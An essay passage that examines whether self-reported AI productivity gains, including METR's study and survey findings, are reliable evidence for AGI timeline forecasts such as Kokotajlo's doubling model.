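If people can't tell how much AI speeds up their own work, their testimony is weaker evidence for either side of the debate about when AGI will arrive. An employee who says that AI has tripled her speed may have gained much less. A sceptic who says that agents save her no time is also guessing, and may work on a project where AI helps unusually little. The measured errors have mostly been overestimates, which weakens the employee's claim more than the sceptic's but isn't evidence that AGI is far off.

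Misjudging AI's present effect may make little difference to a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo, for example, estimated that AI had doubled programming speed, a gain of 1, and expected the gain to double every five months until it reached 19 (20 times the original speed). If AI had made programmers only 1.5 times as fast, the gain would have been 0.5 and would have needed one more doubling to reach 19, delaying his date by five months.

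Errors about how fast the gain grows matter more. If it doubled every ten months instead of every five, reaching 19 would take about 42 months instead of 21. And if AI gave no gain, as METR found among the programmers it studied in early 2025, there would be nothing to extrapolate.

People could be wrong about how much AI helps and still be right about how fast it is improving. In METR's survey, the median respondent put the gain in value from AI at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for a year later, an increase of about 54%. If respondents exaggerated both figures by the same proportion, the increase is still correct. But they gave both figures in 2026, and may have remembered AI as less helpful in 2025 than it was because it had improved so much since. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would avoid relying on their memories.

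How much this weakens a forecast depends on the forecaster's reasons. Amodei, Clark and Kokotajlo expect AI to speed up AI research, so they need good measurements of how much it already does. LeCun's case against language models and Brooks's case about touch don't depend on anyone's productivity, or on whether the programmers in METR's trials judged the time correctly.
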